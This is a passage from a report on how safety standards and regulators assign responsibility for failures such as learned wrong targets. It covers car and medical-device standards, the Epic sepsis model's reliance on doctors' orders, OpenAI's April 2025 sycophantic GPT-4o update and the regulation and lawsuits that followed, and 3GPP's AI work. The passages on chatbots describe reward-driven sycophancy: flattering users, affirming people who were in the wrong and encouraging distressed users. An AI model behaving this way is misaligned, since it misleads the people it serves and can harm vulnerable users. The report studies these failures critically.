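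A redefinition would also be disruptive, since ISO 21448 takes its basic vocabulary from ISO 26262 and other automotive standards borrow from both. Koopman and Widen partly address this objection. They accept that ISO 26262 might appropriately keep narrower terms, as long as it doesn't prevent companies from using the wider ones, and they present their definitions as the start of a discussion.

Their answer to the first objection is stronger. They argue that a company that mainly wants to comply has a strong incentive to read a definition in the way that costs least, and that guidance from outside the standard won't change that. The car-following policy supports this. A company could point to a complete written rule about red lights and to cameras that see well, and conclude that it has no functional insufficiency to report. The better reading depends on a note about derived requirements,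 and a company under pressure to launch is unlikely to look for it.

That is a good argument for clearer wording, though it doesn't require a new definition of safety. ISO could add a learned wrong goal to its examples of functional insufficiency and require developers of trained driving policies to list and test the plausible proxies. It could make these changes in the current revision of ISO 21448, which began on 14 October 2025 under WG 8, according to DIN's *Road vehicles*, a project entry from the German standards body. The new edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026. Its listed scope has the same definition of SOTIF and exclusions as the 2022 edition.

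## Medical devices: from faults to attackers to learning software

Engineers who apply ISO 26262 to cars start with the ways a function could malfunction, whereas those who apply ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, start with the ways somebody could get hurt, whatever the cause. In principle, ISO 14971 has therefore covered attackers since its first edition in 2000, and it now covers models that have learned the wrong target. In practice, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether most higher-risk devices can be sold in the US, did not regard attackers as a realistic threat until shortly before 2012.

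### Therac-25 and the software standards

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which it gave patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had used hardware interlocks to block dangerous beams in its earlier machines, but relied on software for much of this protection in the Therac-25. If an operator corrected the treatment settings quickly enough, the machine could fire its most powerful beam without the parts that should have weakened and spread it in place.

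In the company's 1983 safety analysis, the analysts assumed that testing had dealt with programming errors and explicitly left out any that remained. They put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, which apparently allowed only for hardware failures.

The case was unusual because it involved coding errors. Leveson and Turner write that most computer-related accidents came from faulty requirements, such as omissions and mishandled environmental conditions. Carmakers later made much the same distinction between ISO 26262 and SOTIF. Hardware backups have not regained their old role. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written thirty years after the accidents, Leveson notes that where manufacturers still use these backups, software often controls them.

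The main standard for device software, IEC 62304, was published in 2006. It sets out how manufacturers must plan, write, test and maintain software, with stricter duties where a failure could kill or seriously injure someone. Its first edition also ruled out using failure probabilities like 10⁻¹¹. If a hazard could arise because the software didn't behave as specified, the manufacturer had to assume that it would fail. That rule is sound for coding errors but helps less with a trained model, because the specification may amount to a target accuracy on a set of test cases, and a model trained to predict the wrong thing can still reach that accuracy.

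IEC 62304 relies on ISO 14971 for the rest of the risk analysis. *First experiences with the implementation of the European standard EN 62304*, an account of applying the European version to a radiotherapy unit, describes how the two standards work together. The manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates the probability and severity of each harm, and compares the result with its own criteria for acceptable risk. If the risk is too high, the manufacturer should first try to make the design inherently safe, then add protective measures, and only then rely on warnings to users.

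The definitions behind this process are broad. In ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the third edition of ISO 14971, harm includes injury, damage to health, and damage to property or the environment. A hazard is any potential source of harm, so a device can be hazardous without breaking. The standard leaves each manufacturer to decide how much risk is acceptable. It also doesn't prescribe tools for assessing risk, and *Open ventilator evaluation framework* explains that this is because the tools depend so heavily on the device and its use.

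### Deliberate attack

*Medical Devices* (2012), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, examined FDA's 2001 and 2006 reviews of two devices with known security vulnerabilities. The auditors chose eight areas of information security, including risk assessment, access control and software testing. FDA had considered unintentional threats in four of these areas but had not considered deliberate threats in any of them.

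This distinction was strange, because electromagnetic interference from nearby equipment and a signal from someone who wants to hurt the patient can both disturb an implanted device. FDA said it had not considered a deliberate attack realistic until recently. By 2012 researchers had shown that attacks on a defibrillator and an insulin pump could work, although FDA knew of no real attack.

Waiting for reports from hospitals would not have helped much. GAO found that FDA's system for reporting adverse events was better suited to clinical problems than to security problems, which the people filing reports might not recognise. For example, a doctor whose patient's pacemaker behaves oddly has little reason to suspect an attack.

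After the audit, FDA issued draft guidance on security in 2013 and a final version in 2014. In 2016, it issued guidance on devices already in use. The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a US standards body, took on the standards work. Its *Principles for medical device security* (2016), known as TIR57, explains how to manage security risk alongside the safety process in ISO 14971. TIR57 is a technical information report (TIR), which contains expert advice but, as AAMI (2023) notes, no requirements for manufacturers.

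Seven years later, AAMI's *Standard for medical device security* (ANSI/AAMI SW96, 2023) became the first consensus standard with specific requirements for managing security over a product's whole life. A manufacturer that claims to follow it must have a process for identifying and managing security incidents after sale.

Congress had meanwhile given FDA explicit powers over device cybersecurity by adding Section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022. The section took effect on 29 March 2023 and applies to any "cyber device", meaning one that includes software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to attack. FDA's current guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), describes what an applicant must provide, including a software bill of materials (an inventory of the device's software components) and plans for dealing with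 vulnerabilities after sale. Failing to meet Section 524B's requirements on ensuring device security is a prohibited act.

FDA's reviewers once ignored deliberate attacks as a cause, but attacks eventually got their own standard and statute. This took about ten years from the audit and more than twenty from the first edition of ISO 14971.

### The pacemaker recall and the exchange of findings

The best-known test of these arrangements came before most of them were in force. On 28 August 2017, in its *Important Cybersecurity Advisory*, Abbott told doctors about new firmware, the software embedded in a device, for several families of pacemaker. An attacker near the patient could have sent radio commands to change the pacemaker's settings or stop it pacing. Menon's *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* (2026) reports that about 465,000 patients had an affected device. ITPro's *Pacemakers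 get update after security flaw found* gives that figure for the US alone and a total of about 750,000.

CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency, credits a security company called MedSec with finding the problem, which neither the manufacturer nor FDA had found. MedSec had taken its research to Muddy Waters, an investment firm that was betting on a fall in the share price of the devices' maker, St. Jude Medical (later bought by Abbott). Muddy Waters made the allegations public in August 2016.

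The FDA treated the update as a recall, but no patient needed a pacemaker removed. Patients went to a clinic, where a doctor held a wand over the device for about three minutes while it paced the heart at a fixed 67 beats per minute. Abbott used earlier updates to estimate how often something would go wrong.

| Problem during the update | Rate | Expected number if all 465,000 patients had it |
|---|---|---|
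| Incomplete update, so the device reloads its old firmware | 0.161% | about 750 |
| Loss of the patient's programmed settings | 0.023% | about 107 |
| Complete loss of function | 0.003% | about 14 |

Abbott had received no reports of anyone compromising a pacemaker through these weaknesses. Doctors therefore had to weigh a small, measured risk from the update against an attack whose probability nobody could estimate. Abbott advised them to discuss the update with each patient, and to consider updating the pacemakers of patients who depended on constant pacing only where a replacement was at hand. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites a study in which 25% of patients had the update at their next clinic visit, with no pacing failures. This is reassuring, although most studies would not detect a failure that happens once in about 33,000 updates.

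A case like this needs safety engineers and security specialists to work together. Because the two groups estimate risk in different ways, FDA recommends that manufacturers carry out two separate risk assessments. If exploiting a weakness could hurt a patient, the security specialists should pass it to the safety engineers, and each group should check that its fixes don't create a risk in the other's area. The pacemaker update would go back to the safety engineers because it is a security fix that has a small chance of stopping the device.

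The FDA asks manufacturers to describe how they transfer security risks into the safety assessment, but manufacturers largely have to devise the method themselves. *A modular risk management framework for integrating cybersecurity and patient safety* finds that neither TIR57 nor IEC 81001-5-1, an international standard on the security of health software, specifies what information to exchange, how to trace it or when to escalate a problem.

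FDA's *Abbott (St Jude Medical Inc.) MARCS-CMS 519686* (2017), a warning letter from April of that year, shows how the exchange can fail inside one company. It concerns the company's defibrillators and a home monitor, not the recalled pacemakers. An outside assessor had reported security weaknesses in April 2014. The company then updated its own risk assessments but did not carry the findings over accurately, so risks that the assessor considered poorly controlled were rated acceptable. The company also counted the defibrillators' universal unlock code as a safety measure because it allowed communication in an emergency, although the assessor had identified the code as something an attacker could exploit. The company's own procedures required it to check whether a safety measure created a new hazard, but it had failed to list this one.

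The same inspection shows that having a clear owner does not guarantee that a fault is handled well. Some of the company's defibrillators had batteries that could run down early when clusters of lithium caused a short circuit. This was an ordinary fault, clearly covered by ISO 14971 and FDA's rules. Yet FDA found that the company had repeatedly recorded the cause as undetermined despite evidence from its supplier, and had left those cases out when estimating how common the problem was. Managers and medical advisers heard in November 2014 that no deaths were directly related to the clusters, although the company had already analysed a device from a patient who had died. It kept distributing devices with this battery until October 2016. By contrast, Menon counts 18 FDA safety communications about security between 2013 and January 2025, with no reported injuries or deaths from the vulnerabilities.

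### Guidance on machine learning

AAMI has also extended ISO 14971 to machine learning. Its guide, AAMI TIR34971, began in 2022 as a consensus report developed with the British standards body BSI. Barbella (2023) reports that it was the first AI-related guidance FDA had recognised as appropriate for meeting its device requirements, and that AAMI and BSI published the revised version in 2023. The guide follows the steps of ISO 14971 and adds examples of what can go wrong with a learning system. The training data may be incomplete or biased, users may trust the output too much, and a system that keeps learning may change after its assessment.

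Some of these examples come close to goal misgeneralization. For instance, a model that relies on a confounding variable has learned something that happened to accompany the disease in its training data. A careful team could use the guide to check whether a model has learned the wrong target, but the guide is a technical information report, so it cannot require that check. Guidance on machine learning is roughly where security guidance was in 2016, when manufacturers had TIR57 but not SW96. ISO and IEC have also been working on ISO/TS 24971-2, an international guide to machine learning meant as a companion to ISO 14971.

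FDA's own advice is more demanding. In its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the agency asks manufacturers to describe the model and its training data, test it on separate data that represent the intended patients, report results for subgroups, and explain how they will monitor performance after sale. Testing at hospitals that supplied no training data is especially useful because it can expose a shortcut that works in one hospital but fails in another, though not one that works in all of them.

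Manufacturers can also get planned changes to a model approved in advance. The law that created section 524B also added section 515C, which lets FDA authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. Under FDA's final guidance on such plans for AI, from December 2024, a plan describes the changes, sets out a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their effects. A manufacturer could, for example, retrain a model every year on data from new patients and release the new version without another application if it passed the agreed tests.

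This is a sensible way to handle software that needs regular updates. It also makes the choice of tests more important, because FDA may review them once and the manufacturer may then use them on many versions. A retrained model can reach the same accuracy as its predecessor by relying on different features of the data. If the agreed tests measure only accuracy on patients like those in the training data, neither the manufacturer nor FDA would notice the change.

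None of these documents requires a test for a model that has learned the wrong target. The closest requirement in US law is a general duty to validate the design. Since 2 February 2026, FDA's quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard for device makers' quality systems. Under these rules, FDA explains, manufacturers must show that a product can meet the requirements for its intended use. A model with the wrong target may well fail that requirement in practice, but the manufacturer chooses the evidence, and FDA's AI guidance, draft or final, isn't binding.

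British and European rules leave similar freedom. *Reported best practices for effective risk management of medical devices* finds that the UK regulator's guidance on AI can supplement ISO 14971 but doesn't discuss the risk-management process. The EU's device regulation requires continuous, systematic risk management but doesn't prescribe methods.

Even so, an FDA reviewer who suspects that a model relies on a shortcut can ask for more evidence and refuse the device if the manufacturer doesn't provide it. For some types of device, FDA also sets binding "special controls", which can include particular performance tests. It can therefore already require a test for wrong targets.

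### The Epic sepsis model

A manufacturer faces these questions only if FDA reviews its product. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, offered hospitals a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early treatment matters. Hundreds of US hospitals used the model, which FDA had not reviewed.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on past records from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. The records covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or about 7%. The researchers compared the model's scores before sepsis began with what happened next.

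At a score of 6, within the range that Epic recommended for alerts, the model detected 33% of the 2,552 sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709. It flagged 18% of all stays, and only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. In the study, the probability that the model gave a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Epic objected that the study left out the tuning that hospitals do before using the model. Tuning can change the alert threshold, but that doesn't change the 0.63.

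These results show that the model performed poorly, but not, by themselves, what it had learned. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), a later study at the same hospital, comes closer. It used records from about 77,000 hospital stays. The model looked good when scores from the whole stay were counted, with a result of 0.87, but the result fell to 0.62 when only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis were counted. When the researchers also removed scores from after doctors had begun to act on their own suspicions, for example by ordering a blood culture, the model was close to guessing.

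The model had probably learned, in part, to detect doctors who suspected sepsis. Their orders in the record are excellent evidence that a patient is ill, but a doctor who has ordered treatment doesn't need the alert. This is a looser case than the agent that ran past the coin, because the model was a statistical formula with no goal of its own, and part of the fault may lie in how its developers defined sepsis in the training data. The practical problem is the same, though. The targets "this patient is developing sepsis" and "a doctor thinks this patient has sepsis" were nearly the same in the data, but only the first was useful.

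The study also shows that testing whether a model has learned the wrong target can take few resources. The researchers needed no new patients or access to the model's internals. They thought of a plausible proxy and scored the model on the hours before that proxy was available. But academics ran this test after hospitals had already used the model for years. Epic revised the model in 2022 without FDA requiring it to, reducing the model's reliance on doctors' orders and advising hospitals to train it on their own patients.

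### The decision-support exemption

Hospitals could use such software without FDA review partly because its legal status was unclear. In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed some clinical decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or patterns from devices that acquire signals.
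- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

In its final guidance of September 2022, FDA interpreted these conditions narrowly. It gave sepsis alert software as an example of a device, because a doctor who has to act within minutes has little chance to review the basis for an alert. In April 2024 FDA authorised a sepsis tool from Prenosis, so by then developers had a clear route to authorisation. FDA was therefore nominally responsible for software like Epic's, at least after 2022, though the software had spread before FDA made this explicit.

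FDA relaxed its reading in January 2026. Under the 2022 guidance, software generally had to offer a list of options to stay outside the device rules. Under the revised guidance, FDA does not intend to enforce those rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Such software can still legally be a device, so FDA could change its policy without a new law. Only Congress can change the four conditions, which are in the statute.

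The fourth condition does little to protect against a wrong target. Suppose a doctor reviews the basis for a sepsis alert and sees a fever, a raised heart rate and a recent order for antibiotics. The alert looks well founded because the doctor's own suspicion is part of the evidence. The failure occurs when no alert appears for a patient who has sepsis, and the doctor then has nothing to review.

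Other bodies have tried to cover software that falls outside the device rules. AAMI (2014) proposed standards for managing the risks of health IT, with an emphasis on clinical software, two years before the exemption became law. The federal office responsible for health IT later required suppliers of certified record systems to give users information about predictive models, including how they had been validated. A supplier could meet this requirement even if its model performed badly, because it only had to disclose the information. The requirement took effect in January 2025, and in December 2025 the office proposed removing much of it.

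The exemption doesn't settle whether general-purpose chatbots that people consult about their health are medical devices, because that depends largely on the use their makers intend.

### Whether starting from harm is enough

A device engineer could reply that ISO 14971 needs no special provision for wrong targets. A missed case of sepsis is damage to a patient's health, so it belongs in the analysis whether it results from a coding error, an attack or a shortcut in the data. The list of risks in the standard's scope, from radiation to usability, begins with "such as", so those risks are only examples. This is an advantage over ISO 26262, because a team that starts from "the patient has sepsis and nobody is alerted" can record it without first deciding whether anything malfunctioned.

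The history of security is a reason not to rely on broad definitions alone. The definitions were always broad enough to include attackers, but FDA's reviewers considered only accidents. In their defence, ISO 14971 became central to approval in most countries only after its second edition in 2007, and the two reviews that GAO examined came before that. Even so, the committee evidently saw a need to be more explicit. In the 2019 edition, ISO explains that manufacturers can use the process for risks related to data and systems security, and it names those risks, but not machine learning, in the scope.

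A broad definition is also not enough because a manufacturer can list a hazard and still get its probability wrong. Under ISO 14971, manufacturers estimate the probability of harm, and a maker of diagnostic software will naturally do this from validation data. Suppose a sepsis model catches 80% of cases in those data, because many of the records already contain doctors' orders, but only 35% before anyone has acted. The manufacturer would have followed every step of the process but recorded a 20% chance of a missed case, when the figure that matters is 65%.

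Security specialists faced a similar problem and changed how they assess risk. FDA accepts that past data cannot give the probability of an attack, so it tells manufacturers to assess instead how easily someone could exploit a weakness. The change did not require abandoning ISO 14971, since SW96 uses the same framework. A standard for learning software could also keep the framework and add the list of proxies and accompanying tests, which the car standards lack too. For a sepsis alert, that would mean reporting its sensitivity in the hours before anyone ordered a blood culture or antibiotics.

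## Chatbots that flatter and encourage users in distress

Epic's sepsis model had partly learned to detect a doctor's suspicion, which usually accompanies illness. Chatbots can similarly learn to please users, because pleasing answers are often helpful. When the pleasing answer isn't helpful, a chatbot trained to please will agree with users who are wrong and encourage users who are in danger. This habit of agreement and flattery is called sycophancy, and it can occur without a malfunction or an attacker. The best-documented example is an update to ChatGPT that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days.

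### How training on approval produces flattery

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains an update. OpenAI starts with a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on good answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, OpenAI scores the answers using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure such things as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and the model learns different behavior depending on how much weight each signal gets.

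An example with invented numbers shows why the weights matter. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a plan to leave a job and put all their savings into a shop. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the company's main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If approval has a tenth of the total weight, the candid answer scores higher overall, by 0.77 to 0.72, but if approval has three-tenths, the flattering answer does, by 0.76 to 0.71. The flattering answer takes the lead once approval has more than one-fifth of the weight, and nobody adjusting the weights would notice anything special about that threshold.

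This sycophancy is specification gaming, not goal misgeneralization, so OpenAI could fix it by changing the reward. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, still described it in terms of goals. He told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones OpenAI wanted. He added that the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, had a section against sycophancy.

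### The April 2025 update

OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong. The model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

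The update combined several changes that had each looked good individually, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company had also seen cases where the model's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

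OpenAI had run quite a few checks before the release:

| Check | What it covered | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | No problem reported |
| Hands-on sessions with in-house experts | Whether the model's behaviour seemed right | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
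| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, preferences between answers, usage | Users seemed to like it |
| Test for sycophancy | Not part of the release process | None |

The trial could hardly have caught the problem, because it measured approval, which OpenAI had just begun to reward more strongly. The only sign of a problem was the testers' unease, and OpenAI launched the update anyway. The company later said this was the wrong decision.

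OpenAI's safety tests resembled the committees in the earlier cases. The tests that could block a release mainly covered malicious use, which is the security specialist's concern. OpenAI also tested for misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deception, but used those results more to track progress than to block a launch. Some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process. So even within one company that had a written rule against sycophancy and staff who had discussed the risk for some time, no test was in place to stop the release of a sycophantic model.

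OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement. These changes are sensible, but the announcement mentions no outside body to check whether the company keeps its promises.

### Measuring the effect on users

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set of prompts consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts whose posters the forum had judged to be in the wrong, so the human rate of siding with the poster was zero by design. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. In one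 example, reported by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up commendable and blamed the park.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with either a sycophantic model or one the researchers had modified not to flatter. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, an increase of 25%. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants only imagined being in a dispute.

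Participants also preferred the model that had misled them. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that people rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality. A company that trains its model on ratings like these will tend to make it more flattering, and its customers won't complain.

This is good evidence about ordinary adults, whose average age in the study was 38, but weaker evidence about users in distress. For ethical reasons, the researchers steered participants towards fairly low-stakes conflicts. They also measured what participants intended to do after a single conversation, not what they actually did. The claim that chatbots have pushed vulnerable people towards delusion or suicide rests mostly on individual cases, many of them now in court.

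### The FDA and the intended-use test

FDA's authority over a chatbot depends on whether its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a condition. On 6 November 2025 the agency's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met to discuss mental-health devices built on generative AI. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair, Ami Bhatt, opened by saying that the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools. That left out ChatGPT and most of the other chatbots people consult.

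By then FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none was a generative AI product for mental health. The committee therefore discussed a hypothetical one, which FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes as a prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who are not in therapy. Members wanted trials with better comparison groups than people on a waiting list, a count of the crises the device fails to detect, and monitoring for overuse once it is on sale. They were much more worried about versions that would work without a prescription or make diagnoses on their own.

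Two invited speakers named sycophancy as a risk. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, called it one of two major vulnerabilities of these models, and Andrew Trister of the health company Verily said it could create risks in consumer products. But neither of FDA's summaries lists it among the risks the committee itself identified, which include invented facts, bias, drift in the model's behaviour and unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. A chatbot could pass tests for all of these and still agree with a depressed user who says their friends would be better off without them.

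Several speakers criticized the boundary between wellness and treatment. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research argued that the two overlap, and that a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Sneha Dave of the patient group Generation Patient asked FDA to regulate AI companions as medical devices. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a wellness chatbot called Ash, replied that existing rules already dealt with the main risks of low-risk products.

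One argument for Hull's side is that heavy regulation could also deprive patients of some benefit. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth told the committee about a randomised trial in which his team's purpose-built chatbot, Therabot, improved symptoms of depression and anxiety. But under the intended-use test, a company that builds a chatbot with clinicians and calls it a therapist needs clinical evidence and FDA's permission, while a company whose users confide the same things to a general-purpose chatbot needs neither, as long as it makes no medical claims.

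### The FTC's questions

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries, whether or not a product makes a medical claim. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions. The questions include how each company makes money from user engagement, how it measures harm before and after release, and what it tells parents (FTC, 2025).

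These were the right questions to ask about sycophancy because they connect the business model to the testing. However, the inquiry mainly concerned children and teenagers, while Cheng and colleagues found their effects in adults. The FTC also used a power meant for studies without a specific law-enforcement purpose. Its orders required the companies to answer the questions, but not to run any new tests.

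### State laws on companions and therapy

Several states, including Illinois, had taken up AI for mental health before FDA's committee met, according to Covington's *FDA to Convene Advisory Committee Meeting on GenAI Mental Health Devices* (2025). The Illinois law, signed in August 2025, forbids companies to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. Like FDA's rules, it mainly affects products presented as therapy.

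Laws in New York and California apply on a different basis. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers chatbots that are capable of meeting a user's social needs over repeated conversations, whatever the maker intended. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and from July 2027 they must report each year on how often they refer users to crisis services. People harmed by a violation can sue. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human.

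These requirements are specific enough for a product to fail, but they apply to the crisis and not to the months of agreement that may come before it. A chatbot that endorses a user's belief that the neighbours are spying on them need not trigger a suicide procedure. Reminders that the user is talking to an AI may not help much either. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person, and found no significant difference in how much flattery affected their judgement.

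California's legislature approved a rule aimed at sycophancy in a second 2025 bill, AB 1064. It would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots could foreseeably put validating the user's beliefs ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, worried that the rule was so broad it might amount to a ban on minors using such products. His worry was reasonable, given that Cheng and colleagues found sycophancy in every major model family they tested. A limit on how often chatbots may be sycophantic would have been easier to meet than a requirement that they be incapable of it.

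### The lawsuits of 2026

State attorneys general have sued chatbot companies under existing laws. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes an early suit by Kentucky as a template that other states could adapt to their own consumer-protection laws. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing of its dangers, and asks the court to treat the product as a public nuisance. It also uses sycophancy as evidence. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's statement about the April 2025 update and an analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no".

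Eight more states announced suits on 14 October. The states coordinated their complaints but filed them separately, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in them. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or others. OpenAI answered that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It had introduced a version for teenagers in August, but the watchdog group Common Sense Media reported in October that some of that version's protections did not work as intended.

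Private plaintiffs rely more on negligence and product liability. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a case in which a man with bipolar disorder alleges that GPT-4o encouraged his manic thinking. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three further suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Families have taken such claims to a San Francisco court, where they are learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026).

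### Whether consumer law and liability are enough

*Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, from the privacy group EPIC, says that no law has an exemption for AI. If that is right, sycophancy already had an owner under consumer law. Like ISO 14971, consumer law doesn't depend on finding a malfunction, so a court can ask whether a company misled people even if its chatbot worked as designed.

Legal action can sometimes prevent harm, so the usual reply that courts act only afterward is a little unfair. An attorney general can often challenge a deceptive claim before anyone is hurt, and a case about past conduct can change future products. In August 2026, Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. Companies may also improve a product because they fear being sued.

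But this kind of law is poorly suited to sycophancy, for two reasons. First, much of the harm is too small to sue over. Nobody will bring a case because a chatbot made them 10% less willing to apologise to their sister, although the total harm could be large across hundreds of millions of users, most of whom enjoyed the conversation. Second, a deception claim depends on what the company promised. OpenAI is exposed partly because it published a rule against sycophancy and then admitted to breaking it. A prosecutor would have a weaker deception claim against a competitor that had done neither, but could still claim unfairness.

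Lawsuits are also slow. Florida sued 13 months after an update that users had for less than a week. A judgment will come even later and will concern models that OpenAI replaced long ago.

In the United States, responsibility for this failure is divided, and no body leads. The FDA regulates products sold as treatment, the FTC and the attorneys general handle deception and unfairness, state laws cover suicidal crises and unlicensed therapy, and the courts hear claims for injuries that a plaintiff can prove. None of these covers a model's tendency to agree with everyone. The attorneys general come closest, and a settlement could change this finding if it required OpenAI to measure sycophancy before each release and report the result to the states.

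## Mobile networks: AI models declared outside the standard

No authority can tell the agencies, states and courts that deal with chatbots who should do what. Mobile networks ought to be easier, because one organisation, the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), writes the standards for 4G, 5G and the coming 6G networks. Its working groups report to plenary meetings, which approve new projects and the groups' terms of reference. If a failure falls between two groups, a plenary could assign it to one of them.

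### How 3GPP divides its work on AI

3GPP is a partnership of seven regional standards bodies, including ETSI in Europe. Engineers from operators, phone makers and equipment suppliers write its documents, and the regional bodies republish the finished specifications. For example, ETSI's *5G; Management and orchestration; Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) management* (2025) is the European edition of 3GPP's TS 28.105.

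A 3GPP technical specification (TS) can contain binding requirements. A technical report (TR) records a study and can't impose requirements on products, because 3GPP's drafting rules don't allow the word "shall" in it.

The working groups belong to three larger groups. SA deals with services and the system as a whole. RAN deals with the radio access network, the base stations and their links to phones. CT deals with protocols, including those that AI features need, as Samsung Research's *AI in 6G network Service and System Aspect* explains. *Overview of AI/ML support related work in 3GPP 5G/5G-Adv Systems*, by the then chair of SA (Jain, 2024), is the most useful guide to who does what on AI.

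| Group | Subject | Recorded work or position on AI |
|---|---|---|
| SA1 | Service and performance requirements | Requirements for moving models and training data over the network |
| SA2 | System architecture | An analytics function in the core network that trains models and makes predictions |
| SA3 | Security and privacy | No new threats from AI in the radio network (Release 18) |
| SA5 | Management and charging | Trustworthy models are robust, explainable and fair |
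| SA6 | Support for applications | Services that help applications use AI |
| RAN3 | Architecture of the radio network | Algorithms, models and their required performance are out of scope |
| RAN1, RAN2, RAN4 | Radio signals, radio protocols and radio performance | AI in the link between phone and base station |

Most of these groups are responsible for a part of the network or a stage of the work, and only SA3 resembles the committees that define their subject by a cause of harm. The group that standardises the part where an AI system runs could in principle deal with a misdirected system, whatever caused the problem, but several groups have excluded the model itself from their work.

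### Three positions on AI in 5G

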